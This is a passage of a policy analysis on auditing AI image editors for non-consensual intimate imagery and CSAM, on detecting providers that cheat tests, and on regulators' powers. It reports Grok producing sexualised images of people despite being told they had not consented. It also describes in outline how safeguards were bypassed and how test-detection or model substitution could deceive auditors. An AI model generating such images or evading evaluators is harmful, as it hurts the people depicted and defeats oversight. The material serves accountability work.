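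Anthropic used its redaction rights a few weeks later. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it contains. Under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what belongs in them.

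OpenAI's agreements also limit what outside organisations can publish. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Every audit should include that right, which places very little burden on a company.

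Audit findings about abuse material should be easier to publish than findings about advanced models in general, because a failure rate, the number of attempts behind it and the time taken to repair a fault are unlikely to be trade secrets. The law could limit redactions to attack methods, security details and personal data, but the authority should always receive the full report. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is useful, but the committee is part of the organisation being assessed.

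### Who answers for a careless opinion

An auditor who approves a dangerous service may harm people who never hired the auditor. In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice considered a French company that made breast implants from industrial silicone while the certification body TÜV Rheinland was checking its quality system. The inspectors visited repeatedly but never examined the company's business records or tested an implant. The Court held that EU law required them to do so only once they had signs of a problem, not routinely. It left the conditions for compensation mostly to national law. Someone whose photograph was turned into a fake nude by an approved app would face similar uncertainty if they sued the auditor.

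Unlimited liability would be a mistake because the few competent auditors would leave the market or hedge their opinions. A workable rule would require a named person to sign the audit opinion and keep the working papers for several years. The authority could fine or suspend an auditor for careless work, and victims could claim damages for gross negligence, up to a limit that insurance can cover.

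### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, or confidence in an auditor's conclusion. For limited assurance, the auditor mostly asks questions, reads records and checks whether the figures make sense, then states the conclusion negatively, roughly as "nothing came to our attention that suggests the company failed to comply". For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the auditor tests enough to state positively that the company complied.

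For an image generator, limited assurance could mean reading the provider's test reports, interviewing the staff who wrote them and repeating a few tests. Reasonable assurance would require the auditor to draw its own random sample, run its own directed search, and choose which days and complaints to examine.

Auditors often plan this work with the model *R* = *f* × *m* × *d*. Here *f* is the chance that the service has a serious failure, *m* is the chance that the provider's own checks missed it, and *d* is the chance that the auditor misses it too. *R* is the chance that a serious failure exists and both miss it. Suppose an authority accepts an *R* of 5%, half of all comparable services have a serious failure, and this provider's checks miss 40% of them. The auditor may then miss up to 25% of the failures that remain. If the provider does no testing, *m* is 100%, and the auditor may miss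 only 10%. These inputs are judgements rather than measurements, but a careless provider leaves its auditor less room for error, so it needs a longer audit and should pay more for it.

An opinion should also separate the conclusion from the quality of the company's evidence. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that one of Anthropic's models was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate and relied partly on other evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR drew another useful distinction for later models. It agreed that the risk was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Likewise, an image editor may be safe even if its provider's test report fails to show it, and an authority needs to know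 both facts.

### An audit file for an invented photo editor

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims one by one. The same design works for a photo editor. The hypothetical service below lets people alter uploaded photographs through a website, an app and a programming interface, and suspends users after 100 prohibited attempts.

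| Claim | Evidence the auditor examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Every picture goes through the output classifier | Counts of pictures made and pictures checked, on 30 days that the auditor chose | True for the website and app. On the programming interface, 0.8% of pictures skipped the check when servers were busy |
| A persistent user of the website or app has less than a 5% chance of undressing a real adult | 7,000 differently worded attempts with volunteers' photographs, and 20 test accounts to check the limit | No successes, and the service suspended all 20 accounts on time |
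| No method reliably gets past the safeguards | A directed search of 200 hours | One method worked in 9 of 50 tries on the programming interface. The provider fixed it in six days, and a fresh search found no other |
| The provider retests after every change | 25 of the year's 140 changes, picked at random | 24 retests on file. One loosened threshold ran untested for 19 days |
| The provider corrects reported misuse within five days | 60 of 412 reports, picked at random | 57 corrections on time, and three late by up to 26 days |
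| The safeguards stop CSAM | Hash-matching records and tests with lawful proxies | Not enough evidence to decide |

For the second finding, no successes in 7,000 attempts puts the upper bound on the success rate at 0.043%. The judge that classified the outputs recognised 190 of 200 known pictures, so it might miss about 8% of them, which raises the bound to 0.047%. A user making 100 attempts would therefore have at most a 4.6% chance of success, just within the claimed limit. The three late corrections in the sample of 60 are a worse sign than they look, because as many as about 12% of all corrections could have been late.

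The auditor's opinion might read:

> We give reasonable assurance that the versions of the website and app in use from 3 to 28 May 2027 met the criteria for intimate images of adults. The programming interface did not meet them, because some pictures skipped the output classifier and one attack method worked repeatedly until the provider fixed it. The provider did not retest every change or correct all reported misuse on time. We give no opinion on CSAM, because we had no legal permission to test for it directly and nobody has shown that proxy tests predict the results of direct tests.

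A single label of the kind used under Article 37 would leave out most of this detail. "Negative" would hide that the website works, and "positive with comments" would greatly understate the problem with the programming interface. The opinion leaves the authority to decide whether a gap of 0.8% on one route makes the safeguards inadequate under Article 5, but the authority can now argue about a measured fault. It could send the service to an authorised tester to fill the gap on CSAM.

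A yearly audit alone wouldn't be enough for a product with 140 changes a year. The opinion covers only 26 days in May, so a major change later in the year should trigger a short follow-up audit as well as a retest.

### Scarce auditors, paperwork and small providers

Few people can do this work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff a little over eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. At that rate, a team of ten could finish around 17 assessments a year. Assessing a photo-editing tool should take much less time because the question is narrower, but Europe has many such tools. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, which will train more evaluators but may also draw the best ones towards the largest AI companies. According to Reuters, one measure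 under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would protect trade secrets but worsen the shortage.

Different people can do different parts of an audit, so no one needs every skill. An ordinary audit firm can check change logs and repair dates, a specialist laboratory can attack the system, and native speakers can write the test prompts. The law could also start with the services that pose the greatest risk. Illinois left almost 18 months between signing its law and the start of the audit duty, which seems sensible.

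The objection about paperwork is harder to answer, because a company can produce excellent documents about a poor product, and an auditor who reads only documents will approve it. The implant inspectors did roughly that. Audits avoid this only if the auditor checks the raw evidence. In its May review, for example, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and judged that the survey was too small and coarse to support much of a conclusion. An image audit should require the auditor to run its own tests, and the authority should repeat a small random share of them, as in Gujarat, to give the auditor a good reason to do the work properly.

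Cost is a problem for small providers. If an audit took 400 hours at €150 an hour, it would cost €60,000. That is 0.12% of annual revenue for a firm that brings in €50 million, but a fifth for one that brings in €300,000. Hill similarly argues that constant supervision of banks is expensive and can favour large firms that can absorb the cost.

The level of assurance, like the pass mark in a test, should depend on risk rather than firm size, so small firms shouldn't all be exempt. A low-risk tool could have limited assurance every few years. A small firm that buys access to a hosted model could reuse that model's audit and pay only for a check of what it added, provided it hadn't changed the safeguards. The levy could cover part of the fee for photo-editing firms that can't afford even this check. An openly advertised nudification app needs no audit because the authority can act on its adverts.

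## Checking compliance without full access to the model

An audit opinion on the photo editor that customers used in May is of little use in September if the provider has since loosened a filter. It is worthless if the provider showed the auditor a better version than the one it sold. A regulator that relies on a provider's tests and records has to verify five facts:

- The tested version is the one on sale.
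- The safeguards work on every route by which customers reach the model.
- The provider cleaned its training data as it claims.
- The provider's logs are complete.
- The provider fixed the failures that people reported.

Providers guard their weights more closely than anything else, but a regulator can check most of these facts without taking a copy of them.

### Products that pass the test and fail in use

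Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product built to cheat a test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars detected emissions tests and turned the full pollution controls on only during them. In normal driving, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

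Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reported that Volkswagen's software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. These cues worked because the official procedure was public and always the same. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

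An image service could cheat in the same way with much less engineering, by recognising the regulator's account or the wording of a known test and applying a stricter filter. Uber did something similar to officials trying to catch its drivers. According to Fortune (2017), it traced their credit cards and drew digital boundaries around government offices, then showed the officials a fake version of the app with cars that did not exist. A provider can also mislead testers unintentionally, for instance by giving them a special interface with the newest filter while an old phone app still uses last year's.

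A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA announced that it would add screening for such "defeat devices" to its compliance checks. For an image service, that would mean testing through accounts the provider can't recognise, comparing the results with those of the announced test, and checking that the tested system and the public service run the same files. The Clean Air Act also bans defeat devices themselves, and Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. Paragraph 1a of the EU's Article 5 doesn't mention special treatment of testers. An express ban on such treatment would let an authority punish the deception without first proving that customers' safeguards were inadequate.

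### What each level of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the usual starting point in the debate about access. With black-box access, an auditor can only enter inputs and look at outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and activations, fine-tune the model, and calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the result. Grey-box access reveals some internal information. "Outside-the-box" access covers everything around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the company's own test results.

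Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing alone can't support a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. A developer that knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors also can't examine the filters separately from the model, so they can't tell which safeguard produced a clean result.

Gradients also make attacks stronger, because a program can use them to calculate which change to a prompt is most likely to work. Casper's group points out that some of the most effective attacks on closed chatbots came from running this calculation on an open model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed one. A regulator can do the same without anyone's permission if a sufficiently similar open model exists.

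*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum needed for any informative audit. Such access gives evidence about the actual product, works for any product design, and carries less risk of a leak. This is compatible with Casper's position. An auditor who had the weights but never used the live service would miss its filters.

The case for black-box testing is stronger than usual for the EU's safeguards duty, because the duty concerns what a user can get without significant technical modification, which is what a black-box test measures. Casper's argument is strongest for other facts a regulator needs that prompting cannot reveal, such as whether a provider screened its training data or deleted complaints.

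Later work has mostly drawn finer distinctions between kinds of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about it, and time. It proposes three levels of access and matches them to the wording of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The lowest level, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough to evaluate a minor update. Time matters because evaluators often get only days for work that needs weeks.

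*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, to mean access to logs, hidden instructions and configuration but not the weights. For abuse material, this access is much more useful than a partial view of the model's activations. A law should list the items a provider must show, because two experts could both promise "grey-box access" and mean different things. According to the same study, an outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only black-box access.

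Even extensive access doesn't let an auditor detect every manipulation. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) examines two ways of making a model look better than it is. If a developer edits the model's parameters by hand, an auditor who has both the training data and the code can find the edit. If the developer trains many models and presents the one that happens to score well, almost no level of disclosure exposes the selection, because an auditor who reruns the training gets the same model. A provider could choose among 50 versions of an output classifier in this way. Secret test prompts that change regularly are a good defence here too.

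| Fact to verify | Least access that can establish it | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Tested version is on sale | Brief access to the live servers | Compares fingerprints of the files with those of the tested version |
| Safeguards work on every route | Customer accounts and a list of routes | Repeats the same tests on each route |
| Data cleaning took place | Training data and screening records | Screens the data again and reruns part of the training |
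| Logs are complete | The logs, without the model | Looks for events that its own testers caused |
| Reported failures are fixed | Customer accounts and the original report | Repeats the reported method and close variations |

### Undercover test accounts

An undercover account shows what a customer gets through one access route on a particular day. Regulators can use this method now, without the provider's cooperation, and it requires little more than a phone, a payment card and somebody's time. The results are reliable only if the provider can't tell the tester from a customer.

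*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) explains why an auditor would use ordinary customer accounts alongside an official test. If the auditor sees only an interface that the platform controls, the platform can adjust the answers to meet the threshold undetected. The audit then shows only that the interface complies. A second source of data, such as the answers ordinary customers receive, makes it possible to detect the adjustment.

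*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that random rechecks catch a provider that doctored answers in an official test. The chance is 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>, where the provider doctored *m* of the *n* answers, the auditor rechecks *k* at random, and each recheck of a doctored answer exposes it with probability *q*. If *q* is 0.9 and a service blocked 30 of 1,000 requests only because they came from the auditor, 100 rechecks through customer accounts would expose it about 94% of the time.

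The Grok case shows why testers have to check every way users can reach a model. On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation on the social network X to paying users, but the separate Grok app still let people make images without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). X announced further restrictions on 14 January. Euronews (2026) reported that the non-profit AI Forensics then found users could get around them through Grok's own website or its image tool. A regulator that tested only the bot on X would have seen a marked improvement and missed these workarounds.

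Nine Reuters journalists ran a test that a regulator could copy almost unchanged (Reuters, 2026). They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, told Grok that the person pictured had not consented, and asked for sexualised versions. Grok complied in 45 of 55 cases in mid-January and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The journalists did not ask for full nudity, so many of the results might fall outside the EU ban.

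The success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. The companies did not answer when Reuters asked what they had altered. To find out whether a provider has fixed a failure, a regulator needs both the provider's record of the change and more attempts with the same prompts.

Uber's methods suggest how to keep the accounts secret. Testers should use ordinary payment cards and home internet connections, behave like normal customers for a few weeks before testing, and spread the work over many accounts. They should still expect good abuse detection to suspend some accounts. Testers also still need a testing exemption to try to generate CSAM through these accounts.

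### Statistical tests of which model is answering

A provider might pass a test with one model and then quietly serve a cheaper one. Researchers have studied this mostly for language models, where the customer pays for a named model and another company may run it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several forms of substitution, including serving compressed copies of the model, switching randomly between models, and evading benchmarks.

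AI services often seem to deviate from the models they advertise. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the audited services offering Meta's open Llama models deviated from the published weights. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) cites another study in which 45.83% of the audited services advertising leading brands failed an identity check.

An identity test compares the statistical pattern of a service's answers with that of the declared model. The method in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) asks five questions 50 times each, for a total of 250 requests. The researchers tested it on 16 models, replacing each in turn with each of the other 15. It clearly distinguished all 240 substitutions from honest service, even when both models came from the same family. Such tests are cheap to run and ready for use on language models.

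Partial substitution is much harder to detect. If a provider sends 2% of requests to another model, about five of the 250 answers will come from it. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that an honest provider may use different settings or hidden instructions from the auditor's, which a simple test can mistake for a different model. A failed identity check therefore justifies further questions but does not prove fraud.

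*Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether an image generator is the model it is declared to be. If a program gradually changes a prompt's internal representation from "corgi" to "bagel", each model has its own range in which it sometimes draws a corgi and sometimes a bagel. The method finds a prompt in that range for the declared model. The tester makes ten pictures with it and calculates *C* = |2*r* − 1|, where *r* is the share that departs from the original subject. The declared model should score near 0, which means that about half the pictures depart from that subject. Other models tend to draw the same subject every time and score near 1.

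The tests covered only five open models, and somebody with white-box access has to construct the prompts. A model's owner can do this to expose a dishonest reseller, but if the owner is the suspect, a regulator would have to construct the prompts during an inspection. The prompts also end in strange strings of characters, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could spot unusual test requests and send them to the genuine model.

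*CSF* (2026) describes another method for image generators, which by design assigns fine-tuned copies to their original model. This helps to trace where a nudification model came from. It is little help in matching versions, because a copy fine-tuned on pornography should still count as the same family. Identity tests also don't check the filters around the model, and a provider could divert only requests that contain a photograph of a person, which a test with corgis would miss.

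### Inspection in a secure room

A regulator can avoid many of these problems by sending inspectors to the provider's premises, where they examine the weights, code and data and leave without copies. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites.

A closer precedent is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, England, where specialists examined the Chinese company's telecoms equipment for the British authorities. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the centre belonged to a Huawei subsidiary, but a board chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre oversaw it. Its 39 staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers, and recruits worked under escort until they had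 it. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year. In 2020 the centre produced 30 reports.

The board insisted that the authorities be free to choose which products the centre examined, and complained that a contractual matter had limited that freedom in practice during the year. A regulator of image services would need the same freedom, or the provider would steer inspectors towards its best product.

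For years, the inspectors couldn't even be sure that the code they had read was the code in Britain's networks, because building the same source code twice gave different binaries (the finished programs that machines run). Computing's *Government report warns of security risks posed by Huawei hardware* quoted earlier reports as saying that Huawei could not "repeatably build a product to a consistent binary". By the 2021 report, Huawei had made progress on this.

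Inspection in a secure room gives detailed evidence about whatever the provider brings into the room, but it assumes that customers use the same thing. It requires no new technology, but it is expensive. Britain needed about 40 rare specialists to inspect one telecoms manufacturer's equipment. Image services are easier to check than telecoms equipment in one respect, because the model's weights are a finished file that inspectors can compare directly with the file on a live server.

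### Fingerprints of weights and records

That comparison uses a cryptographic hash. It gives a completely different code if one character of the file changes, unlike the perceptual hashes that scanning tools use, and nobody knows how to construct two different files with the same code. A provider that hands over the code before a test commits itself to a version without revealing it. In the following example, the provider of an invented photo editor does this before its audit.

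1. On 20 April the provider hashes six files: the weights, the prompt filter, the output classifier, the hidden instructions, the threshold settings and the program that connects them. It joins the six codes to a long random number and hashes the result. The regulator publishes this final code with the date. The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses about the contents.
2. In May the provider gives the auditor the six codes and the random number. The auditor recalculates the final code, checks that the files on the test machine match, and runs the tests.
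3. In September an inspector arrives unannounced, picks five of the provider's 40 servers at random and hashes the same six files there. Four servers match completely. On the fifth, the threshold settings have a different code.

The inspector now knows that the weights on these five servers are identical, bit for bit, to the ones the auditor tested. The April code prevents the provider from claiming that the auditor also tested the changed settings. A mismatch doesn't show whether a change was important, so the inspector has to open the settings file, and finds that somebody loosened the output classifier's threshold.

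Matching codes in this example show only that the inspected version is the same as the tested one, not that the tested one was safe. The inspector also hasn't checked 35 of the 40 servers. If four of the 40 had the changed settings, a sample of five would include at least one of them only 43% of the time, and the inspector would need to check 20 for about a 95% chance. A dishonest provider could also keep the approved files on disk but load different ones into memory, or pass some requests to a machine in another building.

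Replaying requests would narrow that last gap. Undercover testers could send 50 ordinary requests and keep the pictures. The regulator would then ask the provider for the random starting noise and settings used for each picture, and rerun the requests on the committed files. With the same prompt, noise and settings, the same model makes a nearly identical picture, varying only slightly between processors, while a different model would make a different picture. If one request in ten went to a different model, the 50 replays would almost certainly include at least one of them. The service would have to record the starting noise for every picture, which takes up almost no space.

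Fingerprints also protect logs from tampering. The provider can hash each day's entries in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one code is left. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the provider prove that an entry was in the log without showing the rest. If the provider sends the final code to the regulator every evening, the regulator can detect later changes to that day's entries.

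A log's fingerprint can't reveal an event that nobody logged. To check completeness, the regulator can look in the log for its own testers' refused prompts and complaints. If the provider drops 5% of events at random, 60 of these planted events will include at least one missing from the log 95% of the time. The regulator also has to check before the provider deletes the log. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and that Google's standard period is 90 days. The provider can keep a fingerprint after deleting the prompts it covers, which suits privacy law, but the regulator can't recover the prompts from it.

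Hashing a large model takes minutes on an ordinary computer, and the software is free. Hashing is the cheapest of the technical methods, and regulators could require it now.

### Tests inside attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. In a process called attestation, the chip measures the code it has loaded and signs that measurement with a key from the manufacturer. An outsider can check the signature to learn which program is running.

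*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a secure enclave to let an auditor test a provider's model when neither party trusts the other. The auditor loads encrypted test prompts into the enclave, the provider loads the encrypted weights, and neither sees the other's material. The enclave runs the test, releases one overall score, and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. This statement is published in a public log. When customers later use the service, another enclave loads a model only if its hash matches the one in the statement, and signs each answer.

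Running the photo editor's model in an enclave would show which weights produced each signed picture, provided the filters and settings also ran there. It would also let a regulator keep its attack methods secret from the provider. It would not make an illegal test legal, because the test would still create the images. But if only a score left the enclave, far fewer people would have to see them.

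The 2025 prototype was slow because it ran a small language model on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on a graphics processor without an enclave. The researchers expected suitable graphics processors to reduce the overhead to about five times. Current hardware has less overhead than that, and according to *πCreds* (2026), many language models run with minimal slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that extends across several graphics processors and the links between them.

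The guarantee holds only if the chip's manufacturer is trustworthy and nobody has tampered with the machine. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a small device inserted between a computer's memory and its socket. An attacker who extracts the signing key can forge attestations. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a robust fix requires changes to the processors themselves, and it is unrealistic to wait for one.

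These attacks need physical access, so they are less of a concern when the attacker is remote. But in a compliance check, the provider being checked may own the data centre. Attestation is therefore more convincing when the provider rents its machines from a large cloud company that would gain nothing by helping it cheat.

Ansari rates attested inference as "near-term", meaning roughly two to three years from general use. None of the four big suppliers he examined (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) offers it through its ordinary model interface, although the hardware is on sale. He attributes its absence to the companies' product decisions rather than missing technology, so a legal requirement could speed up its introduction.

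### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove that it ran a particular calculation without revealing the private numbers in it. It doesn't require trust in any chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how this works for neural networks. The provider commits to the weights, then rewrites the network's calculation as a huge set of equations. The verifier checks these with random challenges that a cheating provider would almost certainly fail. One common technique checks a sum of 2<sup>*n*</sup> terms in *n* rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

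Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one can take much longer. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that proving a small language model's computation for 64 tokens took 147.7 seconds. The same machine had generated those tokens in less than a tenth of a second. Xia and colleagues report that proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model takes close to 15 minutes.

Such proofs are more realistic for filters than for generators. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that the time to prove one run of an older image classifier has fallen from 88.3 seconds to 2.2 seconds. At that speed, a service that makes 10 million pictures a day would need about 255 machines to prove that it had checked them all. Alternatively, the service could commit to the day's results, let the regulator pick 10,000 at random, and prove those in about six hours on one machine. A modern classifier may be larger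 and slower to prove.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that commits to a language model's internal calculations in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only a sampled path through them. A full proof for the same model took 388 seconds. The sampled proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and offers less certainty because it leaves most of the calculation unchecked.

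Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output may be ready sooner than Ansari judged in September 2026. He classed them as still requiring research, a category he puts at five to ten years from use. Xia's survey, published two months later, lists a commercial system that proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter language model at 53 tokens a second on one graphics processor, fast enough for a conversation. However, the survey's examples of proven output all come from language models, and a diffusion model runs its network many times for each picture.

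Proving that a provider cleaned its training data is harder still. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proof of training is meant to show that a model was produced by running a declared procedure on committed data, and the first practical version worked only for logistic regression, a very simple statistical model. For large models, Xia and colleagues report that proving a single fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A newer kind of proof shows that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chose, but it doesn't reveal what was in the training data.

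For now, inspectors can check data cleaning by running up-to-date hash lists over the stored dataset and comparing the results with the provider's screening records. To check that the provider trained on that dataset, they can repeat a short stretch of training from a saved copy of the partly trained model and see whether they arrive at the next saved copy. This gives only statistical evidence, and it works only if the provider kept the copies. Even a perfect proof would show only which data the provider used, not whether the data was clean.

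### Trade secrets and security

Providers have good reasons to resist deep access. Competitors could use leaked weights or training methods. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators can sometimes work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it returns, and that people who assess several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. A leak from an inspection of an image generator is a more serious danger because it could give offenders a capable model without its filters. Leaking a list of the filters' weaknesses would be nearly as harmful.

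Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce these risks. Auditors can develop their programs on a mock version of the model, then send them to run on the provider's servers, so the weights never leave those servers. Contracts can include penalties for leaks. They point out that AI companies constantly hire each other's staff, who probably spread more secrets than auditors would. They concede that designing a secure interface for such audits is still an open research problem, because someone can sometimes reconstruct the weights from outputs that look harmless.

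While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper's group calls this claim unsubstantiated. Google's argument is reasonable for measuring how often a hosted service produces abuse material, but it fails for training data, logs and versions, which input-output tests can't check.

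The sensible compromise is to give inspectors only as much access as a particular doubt requires. Every provider of a capable image system could file a fingerprint of each release and each day's log, and accept undercover testing, without exposing trade secrets. If the undercover accounts get worse results than the official test, or planted events are missing from the log, inspectors should be able to visit the servers and read the configuration and records. They would need to work with the weights only for narrower questions, such as whether a model planned for publication resists fine-tuning, and they could do that on the provider's premises.

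A small company that builds an app on another company's hosted model can't fingerprint the model's weights because it doesn't have them. The supplier would have to file the fingerprint and tell the company which version it is serving, and a supplier outside the EU might refuse.

Every technical method except undercover accounts is harder to use when the operator does not cooperate. Ansari found that most of the tools he rated as ready work only if the company running the model cooperates. An anonymous nudification service will not file fingerprints or buy attested hardware, but a regulator can still open an account there and upload a consenting volunteer's photograph, which is usually enough to show what the service does. For a large service with plausible safeguards, the decisive evidence is more often on the provider's servers, and the regulator needs legal authority to obtain it.

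## Regulators' powers and how they have been used

A regulator can act on evidence of weak safeguards only if the law has named it and it has staff. It needs the power to demand records and run its own tests, because providers won't volunteer logs that make them look bad. The law must specify who has to prove what. Penalties should range from a modest fine for a late repair to one large enough to hurt a multinational. The regulator must also be able to order repairs or take a system off the market, since a profitable nudification app can treat a fine as a running cost. Many providers have no office in the countries whose residents they harm, so the regulator needs some power over the companies that connect them to customers, such as payment firms and internet providers.

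### How the EU divides the work

The European Union's amending regulation gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole charge of two main groups of AI systems: those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Grok on X falls into both groups. Each country's market surveillance authority, the kind of agency that checks toys and electrical goods, supervises most other systems, such as a small firm's nudification app built on another developer's open-weight model.

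Both levels use the powers in Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. An authority can demand technical documents and data, find out who owns a website, inspect premises without notice, and buy samples under a cover identity. For a hosted service, buying a sample would mean opening an undercover account. If nothing else removes a serious risk, the authority can have internet providers restrict access to a website.

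The AI Office can also order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain how it works, require the company to preserve data, appoint outside experts, and charge the company for the cost of dealing with a breach. A company that ignores a formal order faces a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Inspectors sometimes need a judge's permission to enter premises, and they can do so only inside the EU, so the order for access is more useful against an American provider.

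National authorities have no equally explicit right to examine an ordinary image generator. The AI Act gives them access to training data and source code only for high-risk systems, and most image generators are not classed as high-risk. For other systems, they would have to argue that their general power to demand data about a product covers a model's training set. The argument is good, but a determined provider could contest it for months.

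The maximum fine for breaching the new ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €140,000. If half its turnover were profit, it could pay the maximum fine every year and still keep €860,000. Withdrawal and blocking therefore matter much more than the fine against such a firm.

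The AI Office can also accept binding commitments from a company and close the case. This may get a filter repaired sooner, but it leaves open whether the old filter was unlawful, so other providers learn little about what "adequate" means. The AI Office must publish the main content of each such decision, and would be wise to include the test results the company promised to achieve.

### Authorities that are still missing

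EU countries had to name their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, and the Commission can open infringement proceedings against those that didn't. In June 2026 artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that follows the Act, listed nine countries that had named both types of authority the Act requires, twelve that had partly done so and six that had named none. The AI Office and the national authorities nevertheless began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

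A week before the nudification ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking it to enforce the ban actively instead of waiting for complaints, according to the Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026). Lena Schilling, who co-initiated the letter, later compared a ban without checks to a speed limit without cameras (Grüne, 2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that the members were worried that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcement. Belgium's telecoms regulator will probably enforce the ban there, but the Belgian parliament still has to pass the necessary law and has set no date for the vote.

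Her comparison is a little too strong, because the AI Office can act against the largest services in all 27 countries. But the gap is in the supervision of small apps, which make up much of the nudification business. The gap also weakens enforcement that begins in other countries. If one country's authority restricts an AI system for breaching Article 5, the other countries and the Commission have 30 days to object. If nobody objects, the authorities in the other countries must take matching measures, but a country without an authority has nobody to take them.

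The amending regulation requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, and its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but neither sets a number. Member states can easily refer difficult cases to the AI Office. A national authority that suspects a provider under the AI Office's supervision can send a reasoned request. The AI Office then has up to four months to decide whether to act, during which a service could continue to produce thousands of images a day.

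### Britain, Australia and the United States

Ofcom is the best equipped of these regulators. It can demand information, require a company to run a test or demonstration, commission an expert report, and inspect premises. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

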